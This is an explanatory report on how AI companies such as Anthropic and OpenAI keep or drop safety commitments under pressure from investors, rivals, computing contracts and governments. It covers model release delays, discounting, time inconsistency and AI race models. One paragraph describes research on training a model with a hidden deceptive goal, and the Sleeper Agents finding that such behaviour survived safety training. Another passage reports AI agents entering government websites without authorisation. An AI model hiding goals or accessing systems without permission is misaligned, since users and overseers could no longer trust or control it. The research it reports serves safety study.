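# Long-term commitments to safety and public benefit in AI companies

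## What does long-term orientation mean, and why is it hard to keep?

Several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have promised to put safety and public benefit ahead of near-term gain. The two best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began as a non-profit in 2015, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Such promises express a long-term orientation, which is a company's willingness to give something up now for a later benefit to itself or to the public. The opposite is short-termism, which means giving up a larger later gain to show a better result soon.

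Both companies compete to build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and the simplest way to accept a disadvantage now is to hold a finished one back. Anthropic did this with its Mythos-class models in 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had the models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, because of concern about the models' skill at finding flaws in software. The AI commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given anyone with a credit card unknown security holes in every major operating system and browser.

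Anthropic gave up four months of general sales by delaying, and by Amodei's own estimate it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The wait was also a minor inconvenience to ordinary customers. Most of the benefit went to people who had no part in the decision but whose bank, hospital or telephone runs on software that the partners had time to repair. The partners also benefited. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* puts their number at roughly 50, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and asks whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for having too little computing power to serve the public. Mowshowitz answers that so many large firms would not have joined a bluff, and that a bluff would have collapsed quickly. That is a good argument that the danger was real, but it does not show that Anthropic had enough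 chips to sell Mythos to everyone in February.

### Three trade-offs under one name

Calling such a delay "long-term" doesn't specify what the company is giving up or what it hopes to gain. It may be giving up profit now for more profit later. A model that helped criminals rob banks would bring its maker lawsuits and drive away customers, so four months of caution can be profitable. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic made a similar point in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and finances. A shareholder who cares only about money should welcome this exchange whenever the expected later profit is greater than the profit given up.

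A company may also give up profit for other people's benefit and never recover it. Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. When a biologist moves to a competitor, Anthropic loses revenue. If the safeguards prevent an attack, the benefit goes to people who may never buy anything from Anthropic. Economists call this an externality, and it doesn't appear in a company's accounts. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

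Competition adds a different trade-off, in which a company accepts a weaker competitive position to lower the risk to everyone. Both the company's loss and the public's benefit depend on what rivals do. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the cautious company has lost its lead and the public has gained a month. When Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late, he said that the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives his reasoning. Defenders had a real but short head start against models that can exploit software flaws. By October, Anthropic was already saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at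 this.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time on safety work. But no single company can secure that delay alone, and he concedes that some of the coordination needed is legally difficult and requires government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also admits that a leading company can pull others towards better practice with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A company can therefore present either slowing down or speeding up as serving the long term.

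Ordinary business reasoning supports giving up profit now only in exchange for profit later. A company needs another motive, or an outside constraint, to lose money for the public or to fall behind for the sake of general safety. One decision can involve all three trade-offs, and the company need not say which of them motivated it. The share price doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the training delay, but that doesn't necessarily mean investors saw no sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy it whatever they thought of the delay.

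### Who makes the choice

Shareholders own a company and usually elect its board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for particular people or a particular purpose. In an ordinary business corporation, they owe it to the company and its shareholders. American courts seldom overrule an honest business judgement, so a board can approve an expensive delay if it can explain how shareholders will eventually benefit. A delay that benefits only the public is much harder to defend.

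Founders who want to give directors more freedom can change whom the directors serve or who chooses them. They can place the business under a non-profit parent, which controls the company, has no shareholders and serves a charitable purpose. OpenAI's for-profit business developed under one. They can register as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside returns. They can also keep most of the votes for themselves. At Anthropic, public shareholders have "zero voice in how the company is run", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Freedom from impatient investors lets a founder either protect a mission or drop it.

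These promises are often set out in a safety framework, a company's published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took its levels from the biosafety standards of American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg, describes the policy as it stood in 2025. A model at level 2 could give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably and in no more detail than a web search. A model at level 3 could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. When a model reached level 3, Anthropic had to add protections. If it could not do so at once, it had to weaken the model deliberately or postpone the release. Most companies' frameworks have this if-then form, in which the company commits to a response years before it learns what it will have to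 give up to carry it out.

### What a later gain is worth today

Even a company that thinks only of its own profit can reject a sound long-term investment, or accept a poor one, depending on how it discounts future money. Discounting converts a future sum into its present value, which is lower because money held today can earn a return. The present value is the future sum divided by (1 + *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the yearly rate of return that investors require and *n* is the number of years.

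A company could spend $40m today on a safety programme that will bring in $100m in ten years, say by sparing it a scandal. At a discount rate of 8%, the $100m is worth about $46m today, so the company should go ahead. At 15%, it is worth only about $25m, so the company should refuse, even though the programme and the managers are the same. The programme breaks even at a rate of about 9.6%.

Investors demand higher returns from young technology companies because many of them fail, and money promised by a company that may not exist in ten years is worth less today. A high discount rate is therefore not in itself short-termism. Managers are short-termist when they reject a project that is worth funding at the correct discount rate because its cost would reduce this year's profit.

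Discounting shrinks distant harms as well as distant gains. A loss of $1bn in thirty years counts as about $99m today at a discount rate of 8% and about $15m at 15%. Shareholders can also lose no more than their shares are worth, so any damage beyond the value of the company falls on other people. A board that counted only its shareholders' losses would therefore spend too little on preventing such damage, even at a discount rate of zero. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its whole market value was around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could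 outpace safety, which he calls a governance issue and "not an ordinary technology risk".

### Why a promise worth making may not be worth keeping

Even a company that cares about the public and makes a sincere promise faces time inconsistency, the problem that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping later. *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the classic 1977 account by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. Builders expect it to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government ends up paying for defences it never wanted. This happens even though nobody is weak-willed or misinformed. The government makes the best choice at each moment and still does worse than if it had been unable to change its mind.

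A safety pledge has the same structure. In an invented example, a firm pledges to pause development if a model fails certain safety tests. When it signs, it thinks a failure is 10% likely. It expects a pause to cost $200m and the pledge to earn it $50m through customers' trust and easier recruitment. Some years later, a model fails the tests.

| | When the firm signs | When the tests fail |
|---|---|---|
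| Chance of having to pause | 10% | Certain |
| Cost of the pause | $200m | $5bn |
| Benefit of the pledge | $50m, still to come | $50m, already banked |
| Cost of breaking the pledge | Not yet in question | $1bn in reputation |
| Better choice on money alone | Sign: $50m less an expected $20m leaves $30m | Break: lose $1bn rather than $5bn |

Two separate things have gone wrong. The first is a bad forecast, since the pause costs 25 times what the firm expected. An error that large is less far-fetched than it looks. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2bn in the first half of 2025 to $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, according to prospectus figures in the Los Angeles Times, so six weeks of revenue grew from roughly $280m to roughly $3.8bn within a year. A delay does not cost a company all its revenue, because the older models go on selling, but the comparison shows how fast the cost of keeping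 the same written commitment can rise.

The other fault would remain even if every forecast were perfect. Suppose the pause costs exactly $200m, as expected, and breaking the pledge costs $100m in reputation. Signing and keeping the pledge still leaves the firm $30m ahead on average. But if the tests fail, the firm can save $100m by breaking the pledge, because it will already have received the $50m. If customers and recruits work this out, they will not believe the pledge and the firm will never receive the $50m. It will then be worse off because it remained free to break the pledge.

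### What would hold the firm to its word

The remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise costly or impossible to break later. In the main example, the firm keeps its pledge only if breaking it costs more than $5bn. The damage to its reputation would cost it $1bn, so a forfeited bond, a fine, or court damages would have to add over $4bn. A penalty based on the $200m that everyone expected at signing would have been too small to hold the firm to its pledge.

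The total penalty must be larger still if the firm might not be caught. If outsiders have an even chance of noticing the breach, it must exceed $10bn. Tech Trenches' main complaint about Anthropic's training delay is that outsiders can't check it. They never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts, and the company decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) gives Amodei's condition for a longer delay as "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Tech Trenches does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

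Very large fines can also discourage firms from making a pledge at all. A firm that foresaw the $5bn loss, and knew it could not escape the pledge, would put the expected cost of signing at $500m and the benefit at $50m, so it would not sign for financial reasons alone. Only a firm willing to give up about $450m for the public's sake would sign. A truly binding pledge is therefore evidence of a firm's commitment to the public, but such pledges are probably rare. The main alternative to a fine is to give the power to order a pause to people who would not lose the $5bn, such as directors whom investors did not choose.

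Any device strong enough to stop a company from dropping a commitment out of self-interest will also stop it from making a sensible correction. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes AI companies' if-then commitments as often vague and thinly justified, but defends them as early attempts. He argues that research on the risks could take decades to mature, so companies should publish what they have and improve it, and critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions. This is reasonable, since a test written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing in 2026. But a company acting out of self-interest could use the same right to revise and would give the same reasons. The timing of a change and what replaces the old commitment are better guides to a company's motives than the explanation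 it gives. Replacing one demanding safeguard with another before any test has failed is different from deleting a safeguard just as it starts to constrain the company.

We can therefore test any promise to put safety or the public first by checking whether the company kept it when doing so meant giving up a lot. Many reassuring episodes don't meet that condition. In February 2025 Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for nearly a week of extra checks on biological weapons while Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61bn. He called the decision painful, and the company was clearly under pressure, but it lost only a few days. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that users can download and run themselves, for more safety tests. That delay can't have lost OpenAI much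 direct revenue, because it planned to give the model away.

A conditional pledge goes untested if its condition is never met. Tech Trenches makes this objection to an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus in October as still holding to that position. A month later, Amodei announced a delay that Anthropic took on alone. The delay may well have been expensive, but Anthropic chose it without having promised it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the delay and the measures around it as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

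In other cases, the company may have had little choice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see. It is similarly hard to tell whether OpenAI had much choice when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so releasing the model that week might have hurt OpenAI more than holding it back.

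## Where does short-term pressure come from?

Critics of the stock market often blame shareholders when companies abandon long-term plans. They argue that investors want good results every quarter, and that managers who disappoint them see the share price fall and may lose their jobs. Economists have tested this argument on ordinary companies for decades and still disagree about how much harm the pressure does.

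### What happens at listed companies

The most direct evidence of short-term pressure is what executives themselves admit. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed American companies, and interviewed 20 more for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004). In the survey, 78% said they would give up economic value to report smoother earnings, and 55% said they would avoid starting a very profitable project if the project meant missing analysts' consensus forecast for the quarter.

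The survey also asked executives about a hypothetical company whose investors require a 12% return. The company finds a project that would earn 16% at the same risk, so a manager who cares only about value should always accept it. Starting the project would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still hit the forecast of $1.90, but at 59% if the project would bring earnings down to $1.80. One interviewee, at a research-intensive company, described a "disinvestment trigger" in which the company postponed research it knew was worth doing if earnings were going to fall below the range it had told analysts to expect.

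Only about one in ten of the executives approached replied, and what people say about an imaginary project may differ from what they do. But few people have a reason to admit falsely to wasting shareholders' money. Many of the executives also thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because a missed forecast can hurt the share price badly. In the 2005 version of the paper, Graham and colleagues add that managers would rather make business decisions that might do long-term damage than make permitted accounting adjustments. One executive said this was because auditors can question an accounting choice but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision.

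Evidence on what companies actually invest is more mixed. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American firms with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private firms invested about 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 4%. The listed firms also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. But *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman and colleagues, 2021) used American tax returns and found that listed firms invest more, mainly because they spend more on research and development. Whether listed firms look short-termist depends partly on which investments one counts.

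Firms that go public also differ from firms that don't, so *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared firms that filed to go public and did so with firms that filed and then withdrew. Many withdrew because the Nasdaq index fell in the two months after they filed, which had little to do with their own research. The firms that went public produced about as many patents as before, but the quality of their patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% relative to the firms that stayed private. Many skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less inventive. The firms that went public made up for some of this by hiring and by buying other companies' inventions.

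In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, Flammer and Bansal (2017) compared shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, since the outcome of such close votes is largely chance. Firms where the proposal passed gained about 1% in value on the day of the vote. They went on to invest more in innovation, and their profits rose after a small initial dip. This suggests that the firms had been too focused on the short term before. It also complicates the usual view that short-term pressure comes from shareholders, because here shareholders proposed and voted for the long-term incentives.

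Two well-known sceptics doubt that any of this has much effect across the economy. The law professor Mark Roe argues in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018) that investment in plant and equipment has also weakened in rich countries where stock markets matter less, that American spending on research has kept rising, and that investors eagerly buy shares in technology companies with distant profits. The economist Steven Kaplan points out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics have complained of short-termism since around 1980. He argues that if they were right, profits would have collapsed by now, but profits were close to record highs. Venture capitalists should also have made fortunes from the good projects that listed firms passed up, but their returns have mostly been ordinary.

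Later work suggests that both sides may be right. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found that research spending grew more slowly at firms that only just met analysts' forecasts. He estimated that such pressure slows the whole economy's growth by roughly a twentieth of a percentage point a year, which is real but easy to miss in national figures. The sceptics' best evidence is also about profits. If shareholders do well over forty years, their companies can't have sacrificed too much future profit, but they may still have spent too little on protecting other people.

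### Patience with losses

AI investors look like a good example for the sceptics. OpenAI spent $34bn in 2025 on revenue of $13bn (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), and investors still put in another $122bn the following March. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, weeks after reporting an operating loss. A manager at a company losing money like this isn't going to cancel a project to protect ten cents of earnings. Graham and colleagues found that most of the firms they interviewed that had stopped giving analysts earnings forecasts had been losing money for several quarters. These firms preferred to discuss the assumptions behind their business.

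However, investors accept these losses because they expect the spending to make the company much bigger, so they can be less patient with slow growth. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth, which he put at 45% in three months, as "not good growth", and estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's value by about 4%. A safety delay may slow this year's growth a lot even if it barely reduces this year's profit, so it can worry the same investors who accepted a loss of billions.

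### Computing bills

Anthropic has also committed to paying for growth that has not yet happened. At 30 September 2026, it had about $895.4bn of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report on the company's amended prospectus, says $69.8bn of this falls due within twelve months and about $447.5bn before the end of 2030.

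Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96bn, or $67.8bn at an annual rate. Its commitments for the next year are slightly larger than that. It could meet them comfortably for a while, because it held $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments, enough for nearly two years even with no revenue. But its commitments for the following thirty-nine months, to 2030, total about $378bn, or roughly $116bn a year. Anthropic can pay that only if it keeps growing quickly or keeps raising money.

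Anthropic's quarterly results are weaker evidence of financial strain than they look. The company went from an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567m in the third, partly because demand exceeded the computing capacity it had booked and it bought $5bn of short-term capacity at much higher prices. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026) also mentions a $2bn non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn. The net loss of $104bn for the first nine months is even weaker evidence, because Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94bn of it to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements.

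Safety promises can come under pressure if a company's revenue falls and its costs fall much less. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5bn. If its revenue had been 10% lower and its costs the same, its operating loss would have been about $2.3bn, four times the actual loss. Computing expenses already take up more than half of its revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that computing expenses rose by $14.4bn, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of nearly $19bn.

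Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud computing whether or not it uses it. The Los Angeles Times notes that many of its customers, by contrast, can stop spending at any time, and that the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue. Some of the computing deals are easier to end, though. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes SpaceX's prospectus on a May 2026 agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25bn a month until May 2029, or around $45bn in total. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was committed to only a few months of payments at a time. The total of $895.4bn leaves out some likely spending, including another $125bn to $150bn on Google's chips.

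Ten-year contracts reflect long-term planning, but they also commit Anthropic to growth by making it expensive to sell less than it planned. Six weeks of the coming year's commitments cost about $8bn. A six-week training delay wouldn't waste all of that, because a company short of capacity can use the idle chips to serve customers. A long pause in both training and sales would be much harder to afford.

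OpenAI has less revenue and larger operating losses than Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI lost $10.9bn on revenue of about $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, after losing $10.1bn in the second. In February it told investors that it would spend about $600bn on computing, and by July the figure was $856bn (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The $856bn is planned spending up to 2030 rather than signed contracts, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's $895.4bn.

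OpenAI's plan depends on investors for years to come, so the company has to keep persuading them that it is winning. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says that the company expected to spend $278bn more than it brought in between 2026 and 2030, while yearly revenue grew from $36bn to $350bn. More recently, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the expected outflow at $45bn in 2026 and $40bn in 2027. If the $278bn total still holds, OpenAI would need to cover the remaining $193bn between 2028 and 2030.

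### Rivals

Competition can make a company hurry even if its investors would be willing to wait. Suppose two companies each have a model nearly ready, and each can wait to do more safety work or rush to release it. In the table below, the first number in each pair is what the first company gets and the second is what its rival gets. The numbers cover everything the companies care about, including safety.

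| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **First company waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First company rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival waits, the first company gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If the rival rushes, the first company gets 1 by rushing and nothing by waiting. Rushing is better in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way, so they both rush and get 1 each, though both would have preferred to wait and get 3. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or short-sighted.

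*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which companies also choose how much safety to give up. Each company has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The company with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions hold a company back. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A company values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the company doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

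In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. With *n* teams, the team would have won anyway in one case in *n*, so its expected loss from the extra risk of disaster is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they choose total safety. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more teams or more enmity, and more precautions when *μ* is larger, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

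Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
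| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.5 ahead, with *e* at 1, takes only half of the possible precautions, and it takes fewer still if its rival is closer. Today's AI companies look more like teams with close rivals, since they publish their test scores and, as Amodei noted, the American leaders are seldom far apart.

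The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, while in the actual market the second-best company can earn billions. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who can punish a careless winner. It does show that the danger comes from how far apart competitors are and how much they mind losing, so replacing one reckless chief executive may not help much.

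Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, replied that the payoffs in such a race can change. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. A company should wait when waiting has a higher expected payoff than rushing. If *p* is the chance that the rival waits, the numbers in the first table give the condition 3*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 3*p* > 3*p* + 1. This is never true, so rushing has the higher expected payoff even if the company is certain that its rival will wait.

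Now suppose that a company which rushes alone loses customers or pays a fine, so that it gets 2 instead of 4. The condition becomes 3*p* > *p* + 1, so waiting is the better choice whenever the rival is more than 50% likely to wait, and trust in the rival can now change the company's decision. Lowering the gain from rushing alone is one of five changes that Askell and colleagues say would help. The others are greater trust, a higher reward when both companies wait, a smaller loss for a company that waits alone, and a worse result when both rush. They think drug companies, which also benefit from being first, don't race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation and liability make unsafe products too expensive.

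Companies also face this choice more than once. Suppose each expects the other to respond to rushing by rushing in every later round. With the original payoffs, rushing then earns 4 once and 1 in each later round, while waiting earns 3 every round. Waiting is worthwhile if there is always at least a one in three chance of another round. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company plans to have its models help build better models, and that it will lose to its rivals if it can't. A company that expects AI to improve itself soon has more reason to be careful, but also more reason to think that this round is the last one that matters.

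Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that late entrants to a market, who can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes, often do better than the first. If that is true of AI, a company that waits loses less than it expects.

### Employees paid in shares

Many of the people who would have to carry out a delay would also bear part of its cost. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and 1.77 billion outstanding stock options, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. At the offer price of $83, the shares behind those options were worth about $147bn, minus what the holders must pay for them. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce that value by nearly $15bn. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial site 金融界, puts OpenAI's share-based pay at $2.6bn in the third quarter. OpenAI leaves this cost out of its $10.9bn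 loss.

Shares can make employees more patient when they must be held for years, and less patient as the time to sell approaches. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that growth in research spending slows in the quarters when more of a chief executive's shares vest, or become free to sell. Anthropic's staff will become free to sell their shares in stages. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days for the rest and the co-founders up to a year.

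Ordinary employees don't decide when to release a model, but AI researchers have influence because they are scarce and can leave, as OpenAI's board learned when most of the company's staff threatened to quit in November 2023. This influence doesn't always favour speed. Some people join these companies because of the mission and would leave if the company abandoned it, and many at Anthropic have pledged shares to charity. But employees who have pledged shares still have an interest in a high share price, and someone who plans to give away $10m of shares may feel even more justified in wanting them to be worth $20m.

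### Governments as customers

Government buyers may want a model sooner, or with fewer restrictions, than its maker thinks is safe, even though they don't care about the company's quarterly earnings. The direct loss from refusing is often small. For example, in July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each, and $200m is about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

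Governments are hard to refuse as customers because they also write the rules. A government can investigate a supplier or tell its contractors to stop using it, a threat that Anthropic faced in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Competition makes refusing a military use even harder, because the contract may go to a rival with fewer scruples. A government can also encourage caution, for example by buying only models that have passed demanding security tests, but the company's caution then depends on who is in office.

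### What a listing adds

Most of these pressures existed before Anthropic listed. It had already signed all $895.4bn of its commitments by then, and in May it raised $65bn from private investors at a valuation of $965bn (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI still isn't listed, so the stock market can't have forced it to start showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort, but OpenAI has the same rivals as Anthropic and a larger operating loss.

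A stock market listing even relieves some short-term pressure. Anthropic raised $107.3bn from its share sale and the accompanying private placement, and it never has to repay that money. Shareholders who lose patience can only sell their shares to someone else. A private company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money from investors. OpenAI, for example, raised $122bn in March and was on course to use it up by 2028.

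Anthropic's listing adds short-term pressure mainly through the share price. The company must now publish results every quarter, and analysts will compare them with their forecasts. Employees can see what their shares are worth each day and can increasingly sell them. If the price falls, the company has to give staff more shares to keep them and raises less from each new share it sells. Public shareholders can't order the company to rush, but the founders still have to worry about the price. According to CNA, Altman gave concerns about AI safety as his reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026.

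This extra pressure could be hard to see from outside. The executives Graham and colleagues interviewed met their targets by putting off research, hiring and maintenance, which all look like ordinary business decisions. Safety research is just as easy to put off. If the stock market does weaken Anthropic's commitment, the first sign is more likely to be a safety team growing behind schedule than an openly broken pledge.

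## How do AI companies justify giving up near-term gain?

A company that wants to hold back despite pressure from rivals, suppliers and shareholders has to explain why. AI companies have mostly relied on five reasons, one of which dates back to Google's 2004 stock market listing. Some of these reasons can justify larger sacrifices than others, and the most common one justifies only the smallest.

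### Safety that pays for itself

The easiest justification to give investors is that safety makes money. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has said that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that the company's prospectus also describes devotion to its mission as a competitive advantage that helps it attract talented staff.

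Safety can sometimes help a company's business. A bank won't let an AI agent move customers' money if the agent sometimes ignores its instructions. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, the investment analyst Trevor Noren says the more immediate question for shareholders is whether misbehaving models will stop Anthropic from growing. A company's practices may also help it recruit. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is only his account, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates praise a practice to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits care about.

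A company that invests in safety only when it is good for business will spend a lot on stopping its models from deleting customers' files and much less on protecting people who aren't customers. Suppose a safeguard costs $100m a year, brings in $60m of extra business and prevents $500m of harm to people who aren't customers. The world would be $460m better off with the safeguard, but the company would lose $40m, so it wouldn't adopt it. Anthropic's strict safeguards against biological weapons, which rivals use as a selling point against it, may be a real example of a safeguard that loses a company money but benefits the world.

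Some customers will pay for fewer limits on how they use AI models. Anthropic bans the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it tells investors that this ban has cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). The company therefore needed a reason other than near-term revenue to keep the ban.

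### A place at the frontier

Anthropic has argued since its early days that making AI safe requires building advanced models. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's plan to train a model to deceive its users, then test whether standard safety training removed the deception. The model would have an ordinary public goal and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a related experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, found that hidden behaviour survived the training and was most persistent in the largest models, so a laboratory with only small models would have underestimated the problem.

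This is a good reason to have advanced models, but not necessarily to have them first, because a safety team could learn much of the same from a six-month-old model. The case for being at the front rests more on influence. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's size will help him influence the industry's direction, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers leads its rivals to copy them.

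Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023. But the British government had also asked the leading companies for such policies before its AI summit that autumn, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only influence.

The argument can justify almost any speed, because a company can say it must hurry whether it is trying to regain influence or keep it. Ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Anthropic released what it called its best model yet, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* points out. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better practices. He does not think the better practices make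 up for the race, because he considers even Anthropic's practices to be badly inadequate.

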